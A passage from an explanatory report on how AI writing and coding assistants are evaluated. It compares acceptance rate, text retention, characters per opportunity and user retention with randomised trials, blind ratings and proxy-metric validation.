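The Copilot data show how much the result depends on when one looks and what counts as a change.

| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | At least mostly unchanged |
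|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 57% | 81% |
| 5 minutes | 52% | 78% |
| 10 minutes | 48% | 76% |

About two-thirds of the suggestions that users had altered after ten minutes were already different after 30 seconds. Ziegler and colleagues did not know which interval was best. They expected accepted text to become an ordinary part of the program at some point, after which changes to it are no longer evidence of the suggestion's quality.

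Checking retention very soon after acceptance can miss most deletions. Hutchison and colleagues recorded what students did straight after pressing Tab, and the students deleted fewer than 4% of the suggestions they had accepted. In the study of prose and code, programmers had discarded 62% by the end, although they were doing different work from the students.

For prose, the best interval for measuring retention depends on the document. A writer may send an email a minute after accepting a phrase. The text can't change after that, so retention at ten minutes will be high even if she regrets the phrase. Another writer may leave a draft of a report alone for a day and then rewrite half of it.

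Researchers have followed code for much longer. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked about 649,000 lines written by people and coding agents in 215 open-source projects, for at least five months after the projects accepted them. When every contribution had equal weight, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change at any given moment than a human's line in the same project. When every line had equal weight, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because a few huge contributions dominated the result.

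Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a project that receives 100 contributions. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the contributions.

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers ran 88 analyses of this code with different methods. Depending on the method, code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, appeared to last longer than human code, equally long or not as long. For the other agents, mainly Copilot, the direction of the result almost never changed. One common method, which follows lines by their number in the file, often counted moved lines as changed. When the researchers checked its recorded changes by hand, only 36% were real.

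They recommend comparing AI code only with human code from the same project, measured in the same way. Even then, the results vary widely between projects. In one project, programmers and agents had changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%.

Long survival doesn't prove quality either. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-generated files received about half as many changes as human-written ones in their first month. The study concludes that this code does not place an immediate, severe burden on programmers. But a file may also stay the same because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to improve it.

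### Counting characters

Text retention, like the acceptance rate, usually gives one word as much weight as one paragraph. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, a post by the code assistant company Codeium, proposes a measure that includes length:

Characters per opportunity = coverage × acceptance rate × average number of characters in an accepted suggestion

This solves several problems with the acceptance rate. Hiding suggestions that people would have rejected no longer raises the score, and hiding ones they wanted lowers it. Splitting a suggestion in two doesn't change the score if the writer accepts both halves.

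The measure also accounts for speed. Meta's single-line suggestions appeared quickly, but according to *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring*, large multi-line ones could take more than two seconds, by which time the programmer had often moved on. Codeium had a similar problem with a model 60% larger than its predecessor. Its acceptance rate rose, but so many suggestions arrived too late that characters per opportunity fell, and Codeium had to make the model faster to benefit from the improvement.

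However, Codeium had a product to promote. In the post, it argues that GitHub Copilot and two other rivals have good acceptance rates only because they show too few suggestions, respond too slowly or keep their suggestions short. Codeium gives its own score as 1.27 characters per opportunity but has no complete score for any rival, saying only that it strongly believes theirs are lower.

In GitHub's 2022 data, the average Copilot user accepted 25,870 characters over 13,085 opportunities, or 2.0 characters per opportunity. Codeium counts every editor action as an opportunity, while GitHub counts only moments that seem suitable for a suggestion, so this figure doesn't show that Copilot was better than Codeium. A company can raise its score by defining opportunities more narrowly.

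Wordiness would substantially improve the score, contrary to Nick's claim that nobody can do so by cutting corners. If writers accept "I just wanted to take a moment to thank you for your quick reply" as often as "Thank you for your quick reply", the longer version scores more than twice as much. The formula also doesn't penalize rejected suggestions, so an assistant could fill every pause with a paragraph without losing points for the time writers spend reading the ones they reject.

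Codeium's post recommends giving up a little of the score for a large increase in the acceptance rate, because users enjoy accepting suggestions and judge the tool by how often they do so. The Copilot survey gives this some support, since characters accepted per opportunity correlated slightly less with perceived productivity (0.19) than the acceptance rate did (0.24).

GitHub now uses accepted-and-retained characters, which leaves out text that users accept and then delete. This makes padding less rewarding, but only if users remove it. GitHub announced a 20% increase in this measure without saying how long text must remain to count as retained, so outsiders can't tell how strict the test is.

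JetBrains's main measure, the ratio of completed code, is the number of characters inserted by completions divided by the total number of characters written. The company's filter tests showed that this ratio can fall while the acceptance rate rises. It is also hard to estimate before release. De Moor and colleagues could calculate only the number of inserted characters from stored data, because each completion affects what the programmer types next.

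### Two assistants, five rankings

Suppose two groups of writers do the same task. One group uses assistant A, which offers short phrases, and the other uses assistant B, which offers long phrases that the writers later cut heavily. Each group has 1,000 opportunities and types 700 characters by hand, all of which stay in the text.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 200 |
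| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 40 |
| Characters inserted | 400 | 1,200 |
| Inserted characters in the finished text | 360 | 300 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **40%** | 20% |
| **Characters per opportunity** | 0.40 | **1.20** |
| **Accepted-and-retained characters per opportunity** | **0.36** | 0.30 |
| **Ratio of completed code (here, text)** | 36% | **63%** |
| **Share of text** | **34%** | 30% |

Assistant A wins on three measures and B on two. If the writers using B were in a hurry and deleted nothing, B would have 1.20 retained characters per opportunity and a 63% share of the text. It would then win on every measure except the acceptance rate, even though its suggestions had not changed.

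### Share of text in essays

The share of text depends on the finished document, so it leaves out anything the writer deleted. It also leaves out ideas she took from a rejected suggestion and put in her own words. Agarwal and colleagues call their calculation a lower bound because their method can miss some of the characters that remain when someone edits the middle of a suggestion.

Wordy suggestions can also raise the share. If a writer types 300 characters and accepts a 100-character closing paragraph, the assistant's share is 25%. If a wordier version with the same content takes 300 characters, the share is 50%, and the reader has more to read.

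A high share of text taken from suggestions doesn't necessarily mean that the suggestions suited the writer. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Indian participants took more of their text from suggestions than Americans did, but they also changed suggestions in more of their tasks (64% compared with 59%).

The AI's share of the text also does not show how much writers feel the text is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, participants rated their sense of ownership on a seven-point scale. Ratings were about one point lower for the proposal with ordinary suggestions than for the unassisted email, which fits the idea that more AI text means less ownership. But when the assistant imitated the writer's style, the AI's share rose by five percentage points and ownership rose by 0.43 points. A larger AI share could therefore accompany either a weaker or a stronger sense of ownership.

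### Whether people come back

Engagement and user retention can reveal problems that don't show up in counts of accepted text. A writer who finds an assistant distracting may accept a few good phrases and then turn it off. Her acceptance rate looks good until she leaves, and after that she no longer affects the overall rate.

Sahoo and colleagues published what they describe as the first user retention figures for a code completion tool. Of the people who tried the tool, Ansible Lightspeed, 45% used it the next day and 14% used it 30 days later. The average phone app keeps 3% to 4% of its users for 30 days, but people try phone apps for all sorts of reasons, while those who install an Ansible tool probably have work to do in Ansible.

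Lightspeed's 66% acceptance rate covers the 3,910 people who came back and leaves out the other 6,786, who may have liked the suggestions less.

But people leave for reasons unrelated to the suggestions. Among users who gave Lightspeed one or two stars out of five, 66% of comments were about failing to get it to work, often because of installation or login problems, and only 16% were about poor suggestions. A simpler login page might therefore have improved retention more than a better model would have.

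People also stay for reasons unrelated to quality. Agarwal and colleagues point out that Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge include writing suggestions that are on by default, so someone can become an active user without choosing to. When an assistant comes with an office subscription, a company can't cancel the subscription without losing its word processor. People can also keep using a tool out of habit, long after they last considered whether it helps.

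Employers can raise these numbers directly. LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025) reports that some managers require programmers to use AI, and some require a certain acceptance rate. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog warns that programmers may then accept suggestions to look productive. When employers require AI use, high engagement is evidence that people are following the rule.

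Engagement can even rise because an assistant gets worse. A writer who needs four attempts to get a usable paragraph makes four requests instead of one.

### When the suggestion is the whole document

All of these measures work best when an assistant makes many small suggestions. Suppose a writer asks for a cover letter, receives one of 2,400 characters and clicks "insert". If the request counts as one opportunity, both coverage and the acceptance rate are 100%, and the assistant has inserted 2,400 characters per opportunity. These figures would be the same whether she sent the letter unread or rewrote every sentence.

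Text retention can distinguish those two cases, but the tests GitHub designed for short completions work badly on a letter. If she corrects one wrong date, the letter fails the exact test. Under the approximate test, she could replace almost 800 characters, perhaps a whole paragraph about her experience, and the letter would still count as mostly unchanged. A sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show which sentences she had read.

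The same thing happens on a larger scale with coding agents, which usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a project accepts or declines together. In the open-source projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, accepted pull requests from people and agents added an average of about 230 lines, though a few very large ones raise that average. One decision can therefore cover more text than hundreds of inline suggestions.

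It may also be unclear who wrote the text. Rahman and colleagues examined 325 accepted pull requests attributed to agents. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, and a person made some in another 22%. In 6%, a person made all of the substantive changes, and in the rest it was unclear who made them. Counting every pull request attributed to an agent as the agent's work would overstate the AI's share.

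Agents also revise their own work, so a low retention rate no longer shows that a person was dissatisfied. People made 88% of the later changes to agents' code, but within the first 30 days, Devin made about a quarter of the follow-up pull requests that changed its own code. Of 20 such changes that the researchers examined closely, 14 continued the original work or a series of similar tasks. Text retention would still count these as losses.

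Engagement also becomes harder to interpret. Someone who gets a finished report from an agent after one clear instruction may use it for a minute, while someone who has to correct it repeatedly may use it all afternoon.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the measurement company DX, argued in DX's *AI acceptance rate* that the rate had served its purpose, because companies now know that code assistants are useful. She compared it to counting lines of code, an old measure of programmers' work that is easy to collect and misuse. She would still use it when a company is trying out a new tool.

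Tacho's alternative framework covers use, impact and cost but leaves out the acceptance rate. One of its measures of use is the number of weekly active users, which an employer can raise by mandate even more easily than the acceptance rate. The framework therefore depends on its measures of impact, such as time saved.

Sabrina Farmer, chief technology officer of GitLab, told LeadDev that she expects the rate to remain in use alongside more measures. She values it partly because it lets companies compare competing tools, but this argument is weak because companies calculate the rate so differently. Ziegler and colleagues made a stronger argument in 2022, when they recommended the rate for comparing small changes to the same model.

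Companies that build assistants have mostly followed Farmer's approach. GitHub now tests new completion models on accepted-and-retained characters, acceptance rate, coverage and delay, among other measures. JetBrains treats the ratio of completed code as its main measure but still reports the acceptance rate because it is linked to how productive people feel. De Moor and colleagues also ask how long a period such measures should cover. They think short-term measures probably favour features that people enjoy, but doubt that customers will keep paying for a tool that only makes them feel faster.

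Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out that a new model can improve the overall figure by serving the largest group of users better and smaller groups worse. Adding more averages doesn't solve this problem. They recommend calculating results separately by programming language, human language and region, and not releasing a model that harms some groups to improve the total. For a prose assistant, that would mean checking whether a gain among native English speakers hides a loss among everyone else.

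## Which outcome measures have been proposed instead?

Outcome measures track benefits to the writing or the writer, such as mistakes avoided or time saved. To attribute those benefits to an assistant, researchers also need to know how people would have written without it. They can't learn this from usage logs if everyone in the logs has the assistant.

### Withholding suggestions from some users

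A withholding experiment offers suggestions to a random group of people and not to the rest:

Effect of the assistant = average outcome for everyone offered suggestions − average outcome for everyone not offered them

People who were offered suggestions but accepted none count in their group's average. They spent time reading the suggestions and may have taken ideas from them, as some participants in *Reactive Writers* did.

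*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) illustrates why it is useful to compare people who use an assistant with people who write alone. Participants replied to emails alone, with AI sentences they could request, or with AI suggestions for the whole message. Those who requested sentences accepted half of them, about 3.3 of 6.6 per email, which would look like success in a usage log. But only the participants with whole-message suggestions finished significantly faster than those who wrote alone.

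Among makers of writing assistants, Grammarly is known to have run workplace experiments that withheld the assistant for comparison. The hospital trial in California and METR's trials with programmers used the same principle.

These experiments reduce goodwill, because some users lose a feature they like. METR's programmers withheld from the experiment the tasks they most wanted to use AI for, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. People without the assistant may also use a different one. In *Think Before You Accept*, 59 of 129 students said they had used AI for their first drafts, before the experiment offered them any suggestions. A company could also exaggerate its product's value by withdrawing it from long-standing users and measuring only their first week without it.

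### Rating the finished text

In a blind rating, readers score texts without knowing which writers had help. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a language model as the reader. In the study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, got AI feedback at least twice and then revised it. The model scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5, using the criteria of an English language test, without being told which draft it was scoring or which version of the assistant the writer had used. Two human raters spending two minutes each per draft would have needed about 53 hours in total to score the 792 drafts.

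The four versions of the assistant differed in how readily they agreed with users. Naveed and Fain also had 200 other people discuss policy questions with the same versions. Users found the version that put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the final emails did not differ significantly in quality. A company that relied on user approval would have rejected that version.

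An AI grader may favour the same kind of writing as the AI that made the suggestions, so a company should compare some of the grader's scores with those of human readers. Scoring criteria can also mislead. *Who Owns the Text?* told participants that their scores, and therefore their bonuses, would depend partly on complex sentences and advanced vocabulary. Under those criteria, an assistant could raise an email's score by changing "use" to "utilise". GitHub has used a language model to grade suggestions during training, which is different from grading users' final text.

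Unlike outside raters, recipients know whether an email gave them what they needed. Arnold and colleagues draw on theories of communication in which people choose words for their effect on the listener, although the captions in their own study had no real audience. For email, researchers could count how often recipients ask for clarification, or have them rate the reply. This takes longer and involves people who never agreed to join a study. The count can also be misleading, since a cold reply may discourage a customer from asking again. No maker of a writing assistant appears to have published such results.

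Errors left in the final text are easier to define. Arnold and colleagues measured the share of submitted captions that contained a typing or spelling mistake. One researcher checked all 1,308 captions with the help of Microsoft Word, without knowing which had been written with suggestions. The team did not count grammatical or factual errors, which were rare. In an email, a wrong date matters more than a misspelt word, and a checker may need the writer's calendar to find it. Writers can lower the number of errors per email by writing less, and a wordy assistant can lower the number of errors per 1,000 words, a measure close to the score Grammarly uses.

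### Judgement, ideas and skill

*Think Before You Accept* takes discrimination from research on decisions made with AI, in which appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The measure is simple to calculate, but someone has to determine which suggestions are flawed. A company could get a high score by testing people with obvious errors. No company is known to report discrimination for a writing assistant.

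To measure the breadth of content, researchers can count topics, calculate how similar different people's texts are or, like Arnold and colleagues, count the words that a keyboard would not have predicted. Arnold and colleagues corrected spelling first, because misspelt words would look unpredictable. These measures take little computing, but a company needs access to private text to use them. More variety isn't always better, because an assistant could add it by suggesting irrelevant details, and a hospital may want all its patients to get the same instructions.

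*Who Owns the Text?* measures writers' sense of ownership by asking them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection they feel, then averaging the four ratings. The survey is quick, but the average can hide important differences between the ratings. Someone answering complaints for a company may feel fully responsible for an email but have no emotional connection to it, which is probably appropriate. Suggestions in the writer's own style raised ownership in that study, so a company could also raise it without improving the text.

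Finally, researchers can test how well people write after the assistant is taken away. Liu and colleagues did this by asking for a second essay without it, 15 to 20 minutes after the first. The measure is important for students, who are supposed to learn from the help, but may matter less for an office worker who will always have the assistant. The test takes extra time, and a short delay can't show whether skills decline over years.

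Some outcomes can be measured for code but not for prose. Hutchison and colleagues could count how many of 26 tests each student's program passed, which takes almost no effort once someone has written the tests. But a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Companies can also track defects and rework, although defects may take months to appear and people rework code for many reasons. Tacho, at DX, advises companies to keep their existing measures of speed, quality, innovation and programmers' experience alongside her framework for AI.

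### A trial for an email assistant

A company with several hundred employees who answer customers' emails could run the following trial to find out whether inline suggestions help these employees.

1. **Record normal work for four weeks.** Nobody has suggestions during this time. The company's software distributes enquiries at random, so that employees can't choose the easy ones.
2. **Assign employees at random.** Half get suggestions and half don't. The company shouldn't randomise by email, because an employee who learns a phrase from a suggestion can use it in the next email without one. If colleagues share templates, it should assign whole teams, which requires more people.
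3. **Choose one primary outcome in advance.** Here it is the number of minutes an employee spends on each enquiry, including any follow-up emails in the next 14 days. If an unclear reply saves a minute but causes another exchange, the extra time counts against the assistant.
4. **Add a safeguard for quality.** Employees could save time by sending careless replies. Two readers therefore rate five randomly chosen replies from each employee on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had suggestions. The company decides beforehand that it won't accept a loss of more than 0.2 points.
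5. **Run the trial for 12 weeks and wait two more.** This gives the novelty time to wear off and lets the last follow-up emails arrive. The company sets the date of the analysis in advance, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant result would produce too many false alarms.
6. **Compare the groups as assigned.** Employees who ignore the suggestions or turn them off stay in the group that was offered them.
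7. **Turn suggestions off for everyone for two weeks.** The company can then see whether employees who had suggestions now write more slowly or less well than those who never had them.

The number of employees depends on how much they vary. Suppose an enquiry takes ten minutes on average, employees' averages have a standard deviation of three minutes, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a minute. The standard formula is:

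Employees per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

This gives 565 employees per group. The company can reduce that number by using the first four weeks to adjust for how fast each employee was before the trial. If earlier and later speeds have a correlation of 0.8, 204 per group are enough. Two readers would then each rate 2,040 replies, which takes 136 hours in total at two minutes per reply. If employees' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the margin of error is about 0.12 points, small enough to test for a loss of 0.2.

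Giving everyone suggestions and comparing the replies in which employees accepted one with the replies in which they didn't can give the wrong answer, though it would be much easier. Suppose half of all enquiries are routine and half are difficult, and the assistant slows every reply by half a minute.

| | Routine | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes without suggestions | 6 | 14 |
| Minutes with suggestions | 6.5 | 14.5 |
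| Replies with an accepted suggestion | 80% | 20% |

Replies with an accepted suggestion take 8.1 minutes on average, and the others take 12.9. The gap of almost five minutes exists only because employees accept suggestions mostly in easy emails. In the withholding experiment, replies would take an average of 10.5 minutes with suggestions available and 10 without.

The company could try to adjust for difficulty, but it would also have to adjust for everything else that affects both acceptance and speed, such as how tired or confident the employee is. Another problem is that the comparison counts the time spent reading rejected suggestions toward the replies written "without" help.

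The same bias can affect a randomised trial if the analysis leaves people out. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, describes a shop that tests an advertising campaign and compares only the customers who bought something. The campaign changes who buys, so the buyers in the two groups are no longer similar. Likewise, a team that compares two models only on emails with accepted suggestions is comparing different kinds of emails. Chen recommends choosing an outcome that exists for everyone in the trial, such as revenue per customer, with zero for those who bought nothing. Minutes per enquiry also meets that condition.

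### May researchers plant errors in people's real work?

The trial above does not measure how well employees recognise flawed suggestions. Planting errors would be the most direct way to measure this, but it requires some deception. Hutchison and colleagues didn't tell students about the planted errors in advance, because a warning would have prompted them to look for errors. Their university's ethics board approved this. The students had agreed to take part in a study, their extra credit did not depend on how well they did, and they could earn the same credit without using the tool.

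In *Think Before You Accept*, the flawed suggestions were part of a class exercise about using AI feedback. The students were anonymous, saw a note that AI can make mistakes, and discussed their decisions in class afterwards. The university's ethics board approved the use of the data for research only after the course had ended.

In both cases, the errors appeared only in exercises. In real work, they could harm a customer who gets the wrong refund date or a patient who gets the wrong advice, and the writer's consent doesn't cover those people. An employee who misses a planted error might also be blamed for it, or stop trusting an assistant that is normally reliable.

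Software could remove a planted error before the email is sent, but by then the writer may have built the next paragraph on the false statement or repeated it to a colleague by phone. It is safer to plant errors in realistic practice emails that nobody will send, and to explain them at the end. But people may be more careful in practice than at work because they know someone is watching.

Alternatively, the company can wait for the assistant to make its own mistakes and label them afterwards. Experts judge which suggestions were flawed in a random sample of both accepted and rejected ones. They mustn't know what the writer decided, since that could influence their judgments. The company then uses these judgments to calculate discrimination.

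Having experts check real suggestions for flaws creates no new risks for recipients, and the errors are ones that people encounter in practice. But it takes a lot of work if errors are rare. Experts need about 385 flawed suggestions to estimate their acceptance rate to within five percentage points. If 4% of suggestions are flawed, they have to examine roughly 9,600, which takes 80 hours at 30 seconds each. They will also miss errors that only the writer could recognise. If they discover that a customer or patient received harmful advice, they should make sure someone corrects it.

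### The case for using acceptance anyway

A product team with dozens of possible changes can't run a 14-week trial for each. Borst and Sobernig say that experiments with users are costly to set up and that studies of people's everyday work are hard to repeat. Outcomes are also noisy, because many things besides the assistant affect how long an email takes to write or whether a customer replies.

Netflix faces a similar problem with its film and series recommendations. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) analysed 15 A/B tests that compared 50 changes with the existing product. Netflix wanted people to play more titles, but clicks were about six times as sensitive to changes as plays were. About 60% of the changes had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays.

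Chou calculated how much Netflix would gain by launching changes based on clicks alone, plays alone or a weighted average of the two. Clicks alone did better than plays alone, even in tests with 25 million people per group. A good proxy can therefore lead to better decisions than a noisy measurement of the outcome the company wants. The weighted average did best, with clicks weighted at 52% for a typical size of five million people per group and plays weighted at about 90% in the largest tests.

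Good writing is hard to define. Even for code, where programs either work or don't, Borst and Sobernig found 393 measures in 92 publications, and only 53 of those measures appeared in more than one publication. With an email, the reader may want it short while the sender wants it warm. Acceptance rate relies on the writer's judgement, whereas any other scale requires someone else to decide what good writing is. A team testing small changes to the same assistant may reasonably prefer acceptance rate to a score given by a stranger.

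This defence holds only if acceptance is a good proxy. Clicks appear to be one at Netflix, where changes that increased clicks usually increased plays too.

### When a proxy is good enough

A team can test a proxy by checking whether, across many past experiments, the changes that raised the proxy also raised the outcome. The Copilot survey doesn't provide this evidence, because it compared people using the same product rather than different versions of it.

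Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between the effect a team observes on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

Proxy quality = *r* ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is how much the measured effect on the proxy varies by chance within one test, and signal is how much its true effects vary from test to test. If *r* is 0.8 and noise equals signal, the quality is 0.57. A test with four times as many people has a quarter of the noise, which raises the quality to 0.72, but even a much larger test can't raise it above 0.8.

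Sensitive proxies are not always reliable. One metric in the study changed significantly in 37% of tests but scored only 0.22 out of 1 for agreement with the long-term outcome. Another did so in 6% of tests but scored 0.61. The study's weighted combination of metrics changed significantly in 18% of tests and scored 0.67.

A simple correlation between a proxy and an outcome across past tests can make the proxy look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the outcome will be higher in that group, even if the change had no effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore separate these chance differences from the true effects before judging a proxy.

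The other condition is that no important effect bypasses the proxy. Once a team knows how much people accepted, knowing which version of the assistant they had should not help to predict the outcome. Statisticians call this surrogacy. For writing assistants, several effects could violate it:

- People spend more time reading suggestions that they then reject.
- Rejected suggestions change what people write.
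- Accepted suggestions contain more errors that people don't notice.

Each of these could make the text or the writer's day worse without lowering the acceptance rate.

Such violations are hard to detect. According to *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), companies can't test a version of this assumption in practice, although they can keep a library of proxies from earlier experiments. Chen uses data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers to show how serious an undetected violation can be. Predicting the effect on purchases from early signals such as website visits gave an estimate that was off by about 25%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time, and a statistical check for the problem raised a warning in just 11% of the samples.

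Larger tests don't solve this. In Chou's simulations, deciding by the proxy alone led to more false successes as the tests grew when a change had no effect on the outcome. A large test can reliably detect a tiny rise in the proxy, even if the outcome doesn't improve. This matters for acceptance rate because companies can measure small changes in it within days.

A proxy can still predict longer-term results well. *PROXIMA* (2026) summarises a check on 200 Netflix A/B tests, in which predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with results after 63 days. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so the 63-day results did not support about one in five recommended launches. *PROXIMA* proposes looking for groups of users for whom a proxy fails. A writing assistant's team might find, for example, that a higher acceptance rate predicts faster email writing for non-native speakers but not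 for native speakers.

No maker of a writing assistant appears to have published a check of this kind for the acceptance rate. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that a new experiment resembles the old ones, so even a successful check could become outdated. If a company starts training its model on acceptance, the training may raise the rate in ways that no earlier change did, and past experiments will be of little use in judging them.

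Teams don't have to choose between a cheap measure for everyone and an expensive one for everyone. They can collect the expensive one from a random sample and use it to correct the cheap one. Chen recommends a method of this kind, called PPI++:

Estimated effect = effect on human ratings in the sample + *λ* × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect in the sample)

Suppose 10,000 people take part in a trial of a new model, and an AI grader rates everyone's emails. Its ratings show an improvement of 0.30 points overall and 0.35 in a random sample of 1,000 people. Human readers rate only the sample's emails and find an improvement of 0.10. The combined estimate is 0.10 + *λ*(0.30 − 0.35), where the weight *λ* depends on how closely the AI's ratings follow the human ones. If *λ* is 1, the estimate is 0.05 points.

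The human ratings remove the AI grader's systematic error, and the AI's ratings of the other 9,000 people reduce random error. The method needs a random sample with enough cases of the outcome. In one of Chen's tests, where purchases were rare, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

### When people's choices conflict with their preferences

Even perfect data on what people choose may not reveal what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest would prefer someone to take the bowl away.

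Their model describes a person using a media platform as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. The other is thoughtful and compares the platform with other ways of spending the time. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability *q*. Once the thoughtful self has had enough, the person stays only as long as the impulsive self is tempted, which happens with probability *p* after each item.

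Let *v* be the average value of an item that the thoughtful self wants, and let the time spent on any item be worth 1 elsewhere. It follows that:

Average number of items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Average net benefit = (*v* − 1) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Viewing more items is a good sign if *q* has risen and a bad one if *p* has. With *v* = 2, two changes can increase use by the same amount and have very different effects on the user:

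| Version | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

An A/B test that measured only use would rate the two new versions equally. If the platform then raised *p* to 0.85, the net benefit would become negative, and a person who foresaw this would stop visiting altogether, so use would collapse after rising steadily. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it causes this problem by treating every choice as a preference.

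The model is about media, and writers don't accept suggestions for entertainment, but pressing Tab to accept one can also be impulsive. Someone writing to a bereaved friend may accept "Please let me know if there is anything I can do" because it is there, and later wish she had offered to cook dinner. Her acceptance doesn't show what she would have chosen after thinking about it.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences people hold on reflection as their actual ones. One objection is that these preferences aren't always the right ones. For example, a writer who believes in principle that she should word every email herself may be better off accepting a stock phrase at the end of a long day.

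Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms can learn more about their content by combining behavioural models with even a small amount of other data. A company could apply this to writing by showing a random sample of users some of their accepted suggestions a day later and asking which they would still accept. If a new model raised the acceptance rate but users regretted more of what they had accepted, the company would have reason to doubt the improvement. The survey would cost little, but people who answer it may differ from those who don't, and some will defend a sentence because they have already sent it.
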